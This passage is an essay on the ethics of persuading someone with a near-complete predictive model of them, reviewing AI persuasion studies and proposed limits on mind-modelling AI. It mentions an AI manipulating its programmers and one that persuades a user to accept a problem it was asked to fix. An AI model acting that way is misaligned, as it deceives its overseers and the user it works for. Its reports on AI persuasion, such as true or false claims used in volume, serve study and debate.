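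A full model of Ben would help Ana check a selection of facts, because she could find out how he would respond without showing it to him. She would still have to search for a selection that worked. But the result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is often easy. If each fact counts for or against a claim independently of the others, a persuader can mention only the ones in favour. Ana also doesn't need the best possible selection. In the first calculation, she gained 25 points by trying a hundred phrasings that she hadn't chosen cleverly.

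### How well can models predict individuals?

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, was an early attempt to simulate particular people on a large scale. Park's team interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Simulations based only on demographic details such as age and sex reached about 71%, so the interviews added about 14 percentage points.

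Later results were less impressive. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on members of an American panel who had already answered hundreds of questions about themselves. They also gave the studies to "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a particular person based on that person's earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data helped the researchers tell people apart but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers.

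A score of 85% and a correlation of 0.2 can be compatible because they measure different things. If nine people in ten say yes, a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, but it won't predict any of the differences between people, which is what the correlation measures. The two studies also used different questions, and some of the twins' tasks were experiments rather than familiar survey items.

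If Ana's predictor had a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, it would raise her success rate from 30% to 35%. This comparison is only suggestive, because Peng and colleagues measured how well twins predict differences between people who answer the same question, while Ana needs to predict differences between messages to the same person. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an online shop with years of records of which emails a customer opened might predict quite well whether she will open the next one, even if it couldn't predict how she would vote.

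### What does tailoring a message add?

The Zurich researchers tailored some of their Reddit comments to guesses about the people they were addressing, but they never published the study. Other experiments isolate the effect of tailoring more clearly.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without the facts, it was not reliably more persuasive than people, and having the facts didn't make people reliably more persuasive. This suggests that even a little personal information can make a machine more persuasive, though the debates lasted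 only a few minutes and the researchers assigned participants their sides.

Hackenburg and other colleagues tested tailoring on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They tried three methods:

1. They put the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and his own explanation of it into the model's instructions.
2. They trained the model further on conversations that came with this information and nine more facts about the person, such as age and party.
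3. They trained a second model to choose the most persuasive reply, using all the same information.

The third method is close to what Ana does in case 6, except that the second model was far from a full model of anyone. Tailoring had some benefit, but it was small compared with the gains from using larger models and from training models to persuade. The changes that made models most persuasive also tended to increase the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation.

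Salvi's result is more favourable to tailoring, but the two studies used different models, topics and measures of persuasion. The larger study covered some 91,000 persuasive conversations, so it can detect small effects and is less likely to exaggerate them. In terms of the first calculation, its result is what we would expect if most of the useful differences between political messages applied to people in general. Another possible explanation is that an opinion and nine facts are too little to reveal what is peculiar to a person. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would give Ana reason to doubt that a full model of Ben would help her much.

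### Persuading by volume

Language models can now persuade people in text better than skilled humans can, but apparently for reasons that have little to do with knowing the individual. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or a language model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far participants' opinions moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

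| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (third experiment) | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (second experiment) | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI, read their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

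The gap between the AI and the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It had been writing 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive they were.

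There are only 13 such groups, and claims could be correlated with something else that persuades people. The slower AI also gave its readers more time to think of objections. Still, if the AI's advantage had come from understanding each person better, shortening its messages should not have removed all of it. Human persuaders also did no better when they said they had relied on stories, listening or the other person's values rather than on facts. But this did not test tailoring directly, and any persuader in a conversation can adapt to what the other person says.

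A persuader who made only true claims would lose some of this advantage because he would have fewer claims to use. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt he had made things up. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve, an argument it could make to anybody.

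The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Someone who wanted Ben to quit smoking for good, not just agree to quit, would have to talk to him more than once.

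### Using what someone knows and wants

None of these experiments gave the persuader a complete description of the target, but Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did so in a game, reported in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Planning with it means using that understanding to work out how to change their minds.

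In the game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three proposals, each of which affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. In one scenario, about AI policy, the three things are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. This gives nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, and the target knows only five. The researchers designed the game so that the target initially prefers C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others. A persuader who picked facts at random would succeed only about 7.5% of the time, even if it mentioned the best number of them.

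In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask or guess. The persuaders were people or o3, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and never gave information unprompted. In the second, people played the target with values the researchers had assigned to them, and in the third they used their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing A.

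| Target | People, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did 59 points better when it had the description of the target's mind. Without it, o3 asked too few questions and gave away too many facts, including ones that made B look better. The description didn't help human persuaders, perhaps because they found it hard to work out which facts to mention even with all the information they needed on the screen. So a model of someone helps only a persuader who can work out what follows from it, and machines are likely to be better at this than people.

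The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the 43% beside it from 23. The researchers had excluded more than half of the third experiment's games, mostly because the target had not started with the proposal that best fitted her stated values. When they relaxed this rule, o3's benefit from seeing the target's mind was no longer statistically significant. It was not significant in the second experiment either.

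When the target's mind was hidden, o3 rarely persuaded the program but persuaded people about half the time. Moore and colleagues worked out that the messages that persuaded people in the second experiment would rarely have persuaded the program. People's final choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better, so people weren't simply being foolish. When two options seemed equally good, for example, a person might oblige the persuader while the program stuck to its first choice. In the third experiment, persuaders may also have changed what people cared about. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

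This fits the two calculations fairly well. The judge and the program respond only to evidence that bears on their decision, so a persuader needs to know exactly what they believe and want. Most people also respond to the sheer number of claims, a familiar argument or a polite request, and a persuader can use these without knowing much about the person. A full model of Ben would therefore add most where he thinks carefully and cares about only a few things, because ordinary persuasion works least well on him there.

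o3 is well behind current models, which may be better at asking the questions it failed to ask. They may not need to ask many. In the second experiment, when o3 couldn't see what its human targets knew and valued, it asked about this less than once every two games, and people could mention what they wanted without waiting for a question.

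## Whether persuading from a near-complete model is wrong in itself

In case 6, Ana used a full model of Ben to find wording that would make him say yes. Suppose that everything else about the case is innocent. Every word of her message is true, stopping is good for Ben, and she will accept it if he says no. Has she wronged him?

One reason to think this kind of persuasion is wrong in itself is that anyone with a complete model of Ben's mind can control what he does. He still has to say yes, but Ana can get him to by choosing what he reads. On this view, using a detailed enough model threatens his autonomy even if nobody lies to him.

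The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong give this view little support. Ana does Ben no harm. In his 2025 book Noggle held that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, but her message may not lead Ben into a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a doubt about this explanation, since people often experience manipulation as a violation, and the badness of a mistake may not account for that. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a welfarist explanation, that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. But Ana knows far more about Ben than most outsiders do. Her model predicts what he would say, which isn't the same as knowing what would be good for him, but this case assumes that stopping is good for him.

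The same work also gives a Kantian explanation, that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. If Ana has wronged Ben, she has probably done so by taking a decision away from him or failing to respect him.

### Does Ana control Ben's answer?

When Ana asks Ben to stop in case 1, she has to wait for his answer. In case 6 nothing prevents him from refusing, but she doesn't have to take that possibility seriously, because she would have sent a different message if the model had predicted that he would refuse this one.

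The philosopher Robert Kane calls something similar "covert non-constraining control". The controller secretly arranges for people to want to do what he wants, without forcing or threatening them. Kane's example is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members can do whatever they want because the planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have.

Philosophers of free will discuss more drastic cases. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes the standard one, in which someone secretly shapes a victim's mental states so that the victim chooses, of his own volition, what the manipulator wanted. Many philosophers think the victim clearly isn't free. De Marco and Cyr begin *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* with two of Alfred Mele's examples. Chuck enjoys killing people, partly because he worked to overcome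 his reluctance. Sally was gentle until brainwashers gave her Chuck's values overnight. Each then willingly kills someone, but Sally seems much less responsible.

Ana's message left Ben's values as they were. So if Sally is unfree because the brainwashers bypassed her control over what she values, it doesn't follow that Ben is unfree. De Marco and Cyr compare that explanation with "manipulator-focused" views, on which the problem is that someone else is getting their way. Those views have difficulty with versions of the story without a manipulator. If a freak electrical accident had changed Sally's brain in the same way, she would seem no more responsible, even though nobody would have been controlling her.

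Suppose, similarly, that Ana had found her message to Ben by luck. Ben would have read the same words in the same mood and said yes for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that he would have been free then but isn't in case 6.

Ana could still have wronged Ben. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with someone he is glad to see and stays voluntarily, not knowing that the door is locked. He would still have a complaint against whoever locked it. Ana's unsent messages are a bit like the lock, in that Ben never encountered them because the first message persuaded him.

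A remark in the online discussion *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* suggests a test for this. Someone asks an AI to help him buy shoes and ends up with blue ones. If he would have ended up with blue ones whatever he had liked beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated him. Another participant objected that a shop assistant who says "We only have blue shoes" gets the same result, and may be telling the truth. But the assistant didn't choose that fact for its effect on what the customer would do. Ana did choose her words for their effect on what Ben would do, so a fairer test for her would ask how much her way of choosing them leaves for Ben to decide.

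If Ben were left to think it over by himself, he would conclude on some evenings that he ought to stop and on others that he ought not to. The table shows, with invented numbers, how often he says yes on each kind of evening.

| How Ana chooses her words | Yes, if he would favour stopping | Yes, if he would not | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says what comes to mind | 80% | 20% | 60 |
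| She sends whatever the model predicts will work | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| She sends the best message that helps him see a reason | 100% | 10% | 90 |

When Ana sends whatever will work, Ben's own view makes almost no difference to his answer. That is a loss to him even on evenings when he would have agreed anyway. Ana also can't defend herself by pointing out that he said yes, since he would nearly always have said yes whatever his view.

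In the last row Ana uses the same model, but Ben's answer depends on his own view more than it does when she simply asks, because she no longer puts him off with bad phrasing and he no longer agrees just to be nice. So the argument from control is an objection to searching the model for anything that works, and hardly an objection to the model itself. It isn't an objection to prediction either. If Ana had written only one message and used the model to predict that it would succeed, she would have known Ben's answer in advance without having chosen it, much as a woman knows that her husband will want a cup of tea.

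Sarah Buss, who doubts that manipulation takes away people's autonomy, would probably object even to this limited claim, because Ben still makes his own choice. That objection seems right for any one evening but less convincing for all the evenings together, since he keeps choosing but his choices no longer affect what happens.

In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler disagree with Buss about seduction. They think that when seduction by deceit is wrong, it may be wrong because the deceit violates the other person's autonomy. This counts against Ana only if she has deceived Ben, perhaps by letting him think she wrote the message without help.

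A man who gives up an addiction is also usually better able to run his own life. A defender of the autonomy explanation can accept this and say that Ana reduced Ben's autonomy for an evening but increased it for years afterwards. What she did would then be pro tanto wrong but justified on balance. People who think we may never trade someone's autonomy today for more of it later will reject this justification.

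### Managing people and reasoning with them

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* contrasts two attitudes we can take to other people. In ordinary involvement with someone, we may feel grateful to him or resent what he does. When we take an "objective" attitude, we see him as someone to manage, treat or train. Paul Russell explains that Strawson thought the objective attitude appropriate when a person is, for example, a small child or severely disturbed, so that resentment would be out of place. We can talk to such a person and even negotiate with him, but, in a line that The Open University quotes, "you cannot reason with him".

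This describes something many people would dislike about case 6. Ana talks to Ben only after looking up how he will respond, and the conversation is just the last step in her plan.

Strawson knew that we sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, out of curiosity, to work out a policy, or for relief from the strain of involvement. A woman who has to tell her father about her divorce may spend days predicting how he will react to each way of putting it. She still regards him as her father, and she does this because she cares how he feels. Jonathan Bennett tried to explain how far the two attitudes exclude each other, and why. He admitted that he had failed and hoped that Strawson would do better, but Strawson chose not to return to the subject. So the argument relies on an opposition that neither of them made precise.

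Knowing one's listener also has a respectable history. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a good speaker must know how many kinds of soul there are and which speeches persuade each kind, and must recognise which kind of person is in front of him. He compares this to a doctor's knowledge of bodies. He also thinks the speaker must know the truth about his subject, so he isn't recommending flattery, and he prefers conversation to writing because a reader can't get answers from a written speech. Fitting the words to the listener can then help him understand, as when a surgeon explains an operation differently to an engineer than to a frightened child.

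Ana may or may not be using her model this way. One good way to tell is to look at what she does with a predicted objection. Suppose the model predicts that Ben will answer a certain message by saying that he tried to stop last year and became so depressed that he nearly lost his job. If this makes her wonder whether he should see a doctor first, she is responding to the prediction as she would have responded to Ben. But she is managing him if she looks for wording that will keep him from thinking about last year.

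Her good intentions don't settle the matter because, as Renzo points out, manipulating a person for his own good still imposes an end on him, even if that end is his happiness. But the Kantian demand to reason with people can become too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant seems to have had a very intellectual picture of rational agents, which might require us to avoid appealing to feelings at all.

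Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks it looks bad only because the extreme examples are bad. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming a nervous person so that they can enjoy talking to people. If he is right, showing that case 6 resembles typical manipulation doesn't show that Ana did anything wrong. But the comparison with small kindnesses isn't very reassuring, because a host who calms a nervous guest leaves the guest freer to say what they think.

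### What if Ben could model Ana?

Ben has no model of Ana. Persuasion in ordinary life is more equal, since he can usually tell when she is flattering him to get something. Spouses and people in small villages also know each other very well, but their knowledge is mutual. If inequality is the problem, this would explain why people worry about case 6 and not about marriage.

Two people who know each other equally well can still use that knowledge unfairly. Jiahong Chen and Lucas Miotto, writing in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), describe a married couple, Phil and Claire, who earn about the same. Phil wants Claire to pay more of the household bills so that he can save for a trip with his friends. He knows she agrees to things more readily when she is relaxed and well fed, so he gives her a day at a spa, cooks her favourite meal and makes his proposal after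 dinner. She accepts. He hasn't lied to her or pressured her, but Chen and Miotto think he has manipulated her. Most readers will probably agree, even though Claire may know Phil just as well as he knows her.

If Phil had chosen the same moment to persuade Claire to have a lump examined, he would seem considerate. Much of what is wrong in the original story is that he was after her money. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small personal relationships than elsewhere. Her view that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship fits this case, because Claire would presumably mind most that Phil had used the spa day to get her to pay.

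Inequality is also common where nobody objects to it. A doctor knows things about her patient that he doesn't know about himself, and a mother can predict her three-year-old much better than he can predict her. Inequality becomes dangerous when the weaker person can't defend himself. Chen and Miotto think that online profilers differ from Phil mainly in how much they can do, because they can be present almost all the time and may understand a person's current state better than he does.

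Giving Ben a full model of Ana wouldn't obviously help. To predict her messages, it would have to include her model of him, which would now have to include his model of her, and so on. Ana could more simply tell him what she has predicted, but if Ben is contrary, he will refuse when she says he'll agree and agree when she says he'll refuse. She can use her model to foresee either response, but she can't tell him her prediction without making it false.

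Most people aren't that contrary. If Ben wants to stop for his daughter's sake, he may laugh when he hears that Ana predicted he would, and stop anyway. But if hearing the prediction would change his mind, Ana's advantage depends on his ignorance of it. This isn't conclusive, since he might change his mind out of mere annoyance, but it suggests that she should find out why he would, which she could easily do with her model.

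### Privacy

People normally control how well others know them by deciding whom to spend time with and what to talk about. Ben can be frank with his brother and reserved with his boss. A model that works out the rest of his character from a few harmless remarks takes this control away. One explanation for valuing privacy is that it protects us from people who would otherwise know enough to direct what we do.

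This explanation would apply even if nobody had collected any secrets about Ben. With enough general knowledge of how brains work, someone might be able to model almost everyone after studying a few volunteers. Ana could then model Ben without reading his diary, so he would have to object to how much she knew rather than how she had learned it.

But people can live well with much less privacy than city-dwellers expect. Villagers know one another's business, and many seem content. Those who leave often blame the lack of privacy, but perhaps they minded their neighbours' disapproval instead, and would have stayed in a village that understood them properly. This is a fair reply to the claim that being known is bad in itself, but it doesn't address the worry about control, because villagers can't test a thousand remarks on a model of a neighbour before choosing one.

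Chen and Miotto discuss a real practice that comes closer to this, which they call real-time profiling. Someone collects information about a person's present state, such as whether he is hungry or stressed, and uses it at once to influence what he does next. One of their examples is technology that could let the taxi app Uber detect that a passenger was drunk or that his phone was running out of battery, and charge him more. They also imagine a company, MoodX, that works out its users' moods and chooses advertisements to match.

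They argue that this is wrong for two reasons. The first is "psychological hijacking". The hijacker acts to advance her own plan, and in doing so makes some of another person's psychological states serve it. She treats his moods or preferences as less important than what she wants. She needn't understand that she is doing this. MoodX's directors, for example, might know only that the new software increases sales. She also needn't bypass his reason. In another of their examples, a search engine company tries to divide the electorate by showing each voter strong evidence for the candidate he already prefers, at moments when he is calm enough to weigh it properly.

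Their second reason is that profiling is a "gateway wrong", which exposes a person to further wrongs by turning a passing mood into a weakness. An obvious objection is that friendship also exposes someone to further wrongs, because a friend can blackmail him emotionally or betray his trust. They reply that friends treat each other as equals and that friendship creates vulnerability only as a by-product, whereas a profiler creates it in order to use it.

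Ana looks better than MoodX on the first count because her plan takes Ben's interests into account. So does the plan of another company in the chapter, which uses information about people's stress to get them to seek professional help before they hurt themselves. Chen and Miotto find this acceptable but think it still needs a justification. They also think such influence is especially bad when a reasonable alternative is available, and Ana could have asked Ben in her own words. She would have a better excuse if she had already tried that and he was seriously ill.

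Ana does worse on the second count. If she can use the model to find the words that will make Ben stop smoking, she can also use it to find the words that will make him lend her money. She may never do that, but she built the model to influence him, so she can't say that his vulnerability is a by-product of their friendship. Chen and Miotto treat gathering the information as a possible wrong of its own. Ben could reasonably complain that Ana had collected intimate details about him without a good reason, even if she had never sent him anything.

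### Is a predictable choice less free?

The worry about case 6 might rest on a confusion about free choice. All choices have earlier causes, including hormones, childhood and other people's remarks, but we tend to imagine that a free choice has none and starts with the person who makes it. We then call someone manipulated if his action seems to start with somebody else's choice. The more causes of Ben's answer a model includes, the less the answer looks like his own doing, whether or not Ana uses the model. On this view there is no sharp line between advising people and manipulating them. We call influence advice or inspiration when we approve of it, and manipulation when we don't.

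This is probably a good description of how many people imagine free choice, but it doesn't follow that they have no better way to judge influence. Lying to Ben is wrong because it gives him a false belief that he acts on, and we can say this without mentioning free will. We can also ask, as in the table, whether his answer depends on what he thinks, and that question makes sense even if physics determines everything he thinks. Similarly, a warm room would still be warm if someone could follow every molecule in it and had no need to mention its temperature.

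A harder problem is that Ben may be undecided, with no view for his answer to depend on. If Ana begins by talking about his daughter, he will decide to stop smoking and be glad he did. If she begins with how much he enjoys smoking with his friends after work, he will decide to carry on and be content with that. Everything she says in either conversation is true and relevant. There may then be no fact about what he would "really" have decided, in which case the evening doesn't belong in either column of the table. Ana can choose which conversation to have even if she limits herself to messages that help him see a reason, because both conversations do that.

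There are several standards by which she might try to avoid settling the matter for him:

- She could aim to leave him wanting whatever he would have wanted if she had said nothing. But telling people useful facts often changes what they want, so this would rule out a good deal of honest advice.
- She could aim at what he would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. But he might reach different conclusions depending on where he started, and nobody knows what unlimited reflection would do to a person.
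- She could inform him and not care what he decides. This might suit a librarian. A teacher has to care whether her pupils understand, though, and what people understand affects what they want.
- She could rely on his own judgement of which kinds of influence are acceptable. She would have to ask him beforehand, because if she changes him thoroughly enough he will approve of it afterwards.

The last of these seems the most useful, but it won't always give a definite answer. Some influences are still worse than others, just as some men are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs a man must lose to be bald.

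The case where Ben is undecided shows one way a full model changes Ana's position. Without the model, she would have started with his daughter or his friends more or less by accident, and he could hardly have blamed her for the result. Once she knows which opening topic leads to which decision, she can't pick one innocently. She could toss a coin, or tell him there are two things to talk about and ask where he wants to start.

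### Which right would Ana infringe?

Sophie Gibert thinks it is a mistake to look for something wrong with manipulation as such. Her introduction to her article appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), and in it she rejects the common idea that manipulation is wrong because it damages or bypasses someone's practical reasoning. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that the wrong is then "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights".

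*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) sets out the examples Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe until he takes foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his insecurity about his masculinity. Each makes another person reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, even pro tanto.

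Parmer replies that people do argue about whether such tactics are acceptable in court, business and sport. Where they are acceptable, this may be because competitors share conventions that benefit everyone, as players benefit from a better game. The hostage taker isn't owed an apology for having to listen to the negotiator, but he isn't owed one for being locked up either, and locking people up is normally wrong. So manipulation could still be wrong by default, so that anyone who does it needs a special justification. Ben hasn't entered a contest with Ana, so if she has manipulated him, she needs such a justification.

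Parmer also objects that Gibert brings in new rights when she needs them. In one case, Molly tells Tom, who is short, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. This is true, but Molly says it so that Tom will give up on Sue and go out with Molly instead. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it will be very difficult to justify that right while denying that there is a right not to be manipulated.

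Gibert's view is useful even to people who reject it, because it requires Ben to specify his complaint. He may have a right to privacy, if Ana took information he hadn't chosen to give her, or a right not to be misled, if she let him believe she was asking on the spur of the moment. If she did neither, and he has no other relevant right, then on Gibert's view he has no complaint.

He could try to claim a right to have his decision make a difference. This right would apply in other cases too. Suppose a company interviews a woman for a job it has already promised to someone else. She can object even if the other candidate was better, because the company invited her as though it hadn't decided, when nothing she said could have counted. Ana did something similar if she searched for whatever wording would work. A request leaves the decision to the person who hears it, but she made hers after making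 it almost certain that he would agree.

### Having the model, searching it and hiding it

Merely having a full model of someone can't always be wrong. A woman who has been married for forty years may be able to predict nearly everything her husband will say. She didn't set out to learn this, and she can't forget it whenever she wants a favour. Ana, however, can leave her model switched off, so it is reasonable to expect more restraint from her than from a wife, even if the two know equally much.

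If Ana does consult the model, a lot depends on what she asks it. She might ask which phrasings would humiliate Ben so that she can avoid them, which is only unusually thorough tact. She might ask what he has misunderstood about nicotine patches so that she can explain them better. Or she might ask what will make him agree. The objections about control and managing people apply mainly to this last question, even if she could have written the message that persuades him without the model.

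If Ana hides the search, Ben has a further complaint, but telling him about it wouldn't resolve all his complaints. The man who tempted his alcoholic colleague made no secret of what he was doing, and if Ben can't help agreeing to a well-chosen message, knowing that Ana chose it well may only frustrate him. The timing also matters, because Ben can ask Ana not to use the model only if she tells him about it beforehand.

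She could also spoil the disclosure by using the model to write it. There are thousands of true ways to say "I have a model of you, may I use it?", and Ben would probably agree to at least one of them on almost any evening. If she used the model to find that wording, his permission would be worth as little as his promise to stop smoking. She would have to ask in her own words, without knowing what he would say.

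This is a matter of degree. In the invented figures, Ben's own view made a difference of 60 points when Ana said whatever came to mind. If she knew only that he is more agreeable after dinner, the difference might be 57, and a skilled fundraiser might get it down to 45. No threshold separates these cases, and anyone who objects when the difference is 5 should probably object slightly when it is 45. How far the decision was Ben's to make also matters. Using a full model to get him to close a window would be peculiar, but he would have little to complain about. Whether he smokes is much more his own business, and whom he marries is even more so.

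## Limits on building and using models of people

Nobody can build a full model of Ben yet, so there is still time to decide what people may do with one. Some proposed rules would stop Ana from having the model. Others would limit how she uses it, and a few would apply only to the message she sends.

A variant of case 6 tests these rules. Ben has tried to stop smoking four times, knows that Ana can predict what will move him, and asks her to use her model of him to help him quit. Forbidding this would stop Ana from doing what Ben wants, but anyone who would allow it has to explain why his request makes it acceptable.

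### Not building the model

The strictest proposal is the "behaviorist genie". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes a genie whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might know that people need food and sleep but be unable to work out how to talk someone into anything.

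Designers who restrict an AI from modelling minds in detail would mainly want to stop it from manipulating its programmers, which is difficult without a good idea of how they think. They would also want to avoid "mindcrime". A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, and the AI could make it suffer or destroy it in the course of a calculation. If Ana's model of Ben were conscious, she would have put thousands of Bens through the same conversation to find her message. The restriction would also keep the AI from modelling alien civilisations or distant superintelligences, and might make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

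An AI that knows little about people has fewer bad shortcuts for completing a task. Suppose Ben asks an AI to make his flat more comfortable. If the AI understood him completely, it might find it easier to persuade him to like the flat than to fix the heating.

Arbital suggests that such an AI could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, and that this would be enough for some very important achievements. It could perhaps design a better nicotine patch, but it couldn't explain why Ben keeps forgetting to put his on. It also couldn't learn what people value by studying them, which is one of the more obvious ways to get an AI to do what people want.

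The rule is hard to enforce because people affect almost everything. An AI that predicts traffic or the price of bread is partly predicting what people will do, and its designers would need a reliable way to detect this. They could approve each new subject by hand only if new subjects came up slowly enough for a person to review them.

An AI can also learn to manipulate people without anything that looks like a model of a mind. For example, an algorithm that keeps whichever notifications hold users' attention only has to record which ones did. So a ban on detailed models would achieve little unless it also limited what systems learn from people's reactions.

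A comment below the entry makes two objections. The first is that people would be very unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety. That looks right, since companies now sell language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about how people think. The second is that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will cause trouble anyway. That may be true, but it isn't a strong reason to drop the precaution, because people often guard against faults they haven't found.

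### Confining the model to one purpose

A milder proposal would let an AI use a detailed model of a person for one approved purpose, such as finding the cause of his depression. It would have to use a crude model for everything else, including any planning. For example, Ben's doctor might learn that his depression began when he started working nights, but the AI that plans his shopping would not have that information.

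A limit on building or using a detailed model of a person can work only if someone can find that model inside the AI and see when the AI is using it. That would be difficult with present language models, because one network holds what the system has learned about people along with everything else.

The rule fails if even a little information gets out. In the earlier calculation, Ana's chance of success rose from 30% to about 55% if she knew which of a hundred phrasings was best. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one phrasing out of a hundred, since they can distinguish 128 possibilities. Even one answer, telling her which of two random phrasings is better, raises her chance to about 36%. A doctor's report wouldn't contain such answers by accident, but an AI that was trying to persuade Ben might find a way to get them.

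Diagnosis is also hard to separate from planning. Once the doctor knows what is wrong, she has to decide how to tell Ben, and much of the treatment for depression is talking. She might upset him needlessly if she is allowed only the crude model for this, but if she uses the detailed one, she is choosing words by their predicted effect, much as Ana does.

Restricting who can use the model may be more practical than restricting which thoughts it covers. Hospitals restrict access to medical records in this way, and a clerk who looks up his neighbour's illness has done wrong even though the hospital was entitled to hold the record. Under this rule, Ben's doctor could consult the model and Ana couldn't. But some people with access will also want something from Ben, such as his agreement to join a drug trial.

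### Asking the person modelled

A third approach is to leave the decision to Ben. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one person's data to predict and simulate what that person would do in new situations. Researchers had already built such models of individual chess players.

One of their examples is close to case 6. A man practises for a job interview on a model of the interviewer. He tries boasting, then starts again and tries being modest. He learns what to leave out. He also learns that she likes baseball, has two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, so he can work these subjects into the conversation. The interviewer might benefit if he learns to explain his real strengths clearly. But he might also learn to charm her into overlooking that he has few strengths.

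McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that people normally take a risk when they try to find out what someone is like. An applicant who makes a joke to see whether his interviewer has a sense of humour also reveals something about himself, and he can't take the joke back. If he had a model of her, he could try the joke on it a hundred times without her learning anything about him. They compare this to the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero relives the same day until he knows exactly what to say to the woman he wants.

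Models of people also raise the question of consent, even if they use only public information. A man may know that anyone can read his old posts but not expect anyone to practise on a copy of him. Before a first date, asking his friend what he likes to talk about seems different from rehearsing the whole evening with a model of him, partly because the model may capture things his friends never noticed.

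A rule that requires the modelled person's consent would forbid case 6 and allow the variant. It would also forbid some useful or harmless things, such as a historian modelling a dead politician, or a woman practising on a model of her abusive father before confronting him. It would be easy to write an exception for the dead but harder to write one for people with a good reason, because Ana would say she has one.

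Consent can also fail to protect people. The opening chapter of Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users through an app that asked questions about personality. Those who answered had supposedly agreed to let the company track them online, but they also gave it a great deal of data about their friends, who hadn't answered any questions. A model of Ben might similarly draw on his sister's messages. And if his employer made the model a condition of the job, Ben might agree to it only because he needed the money.

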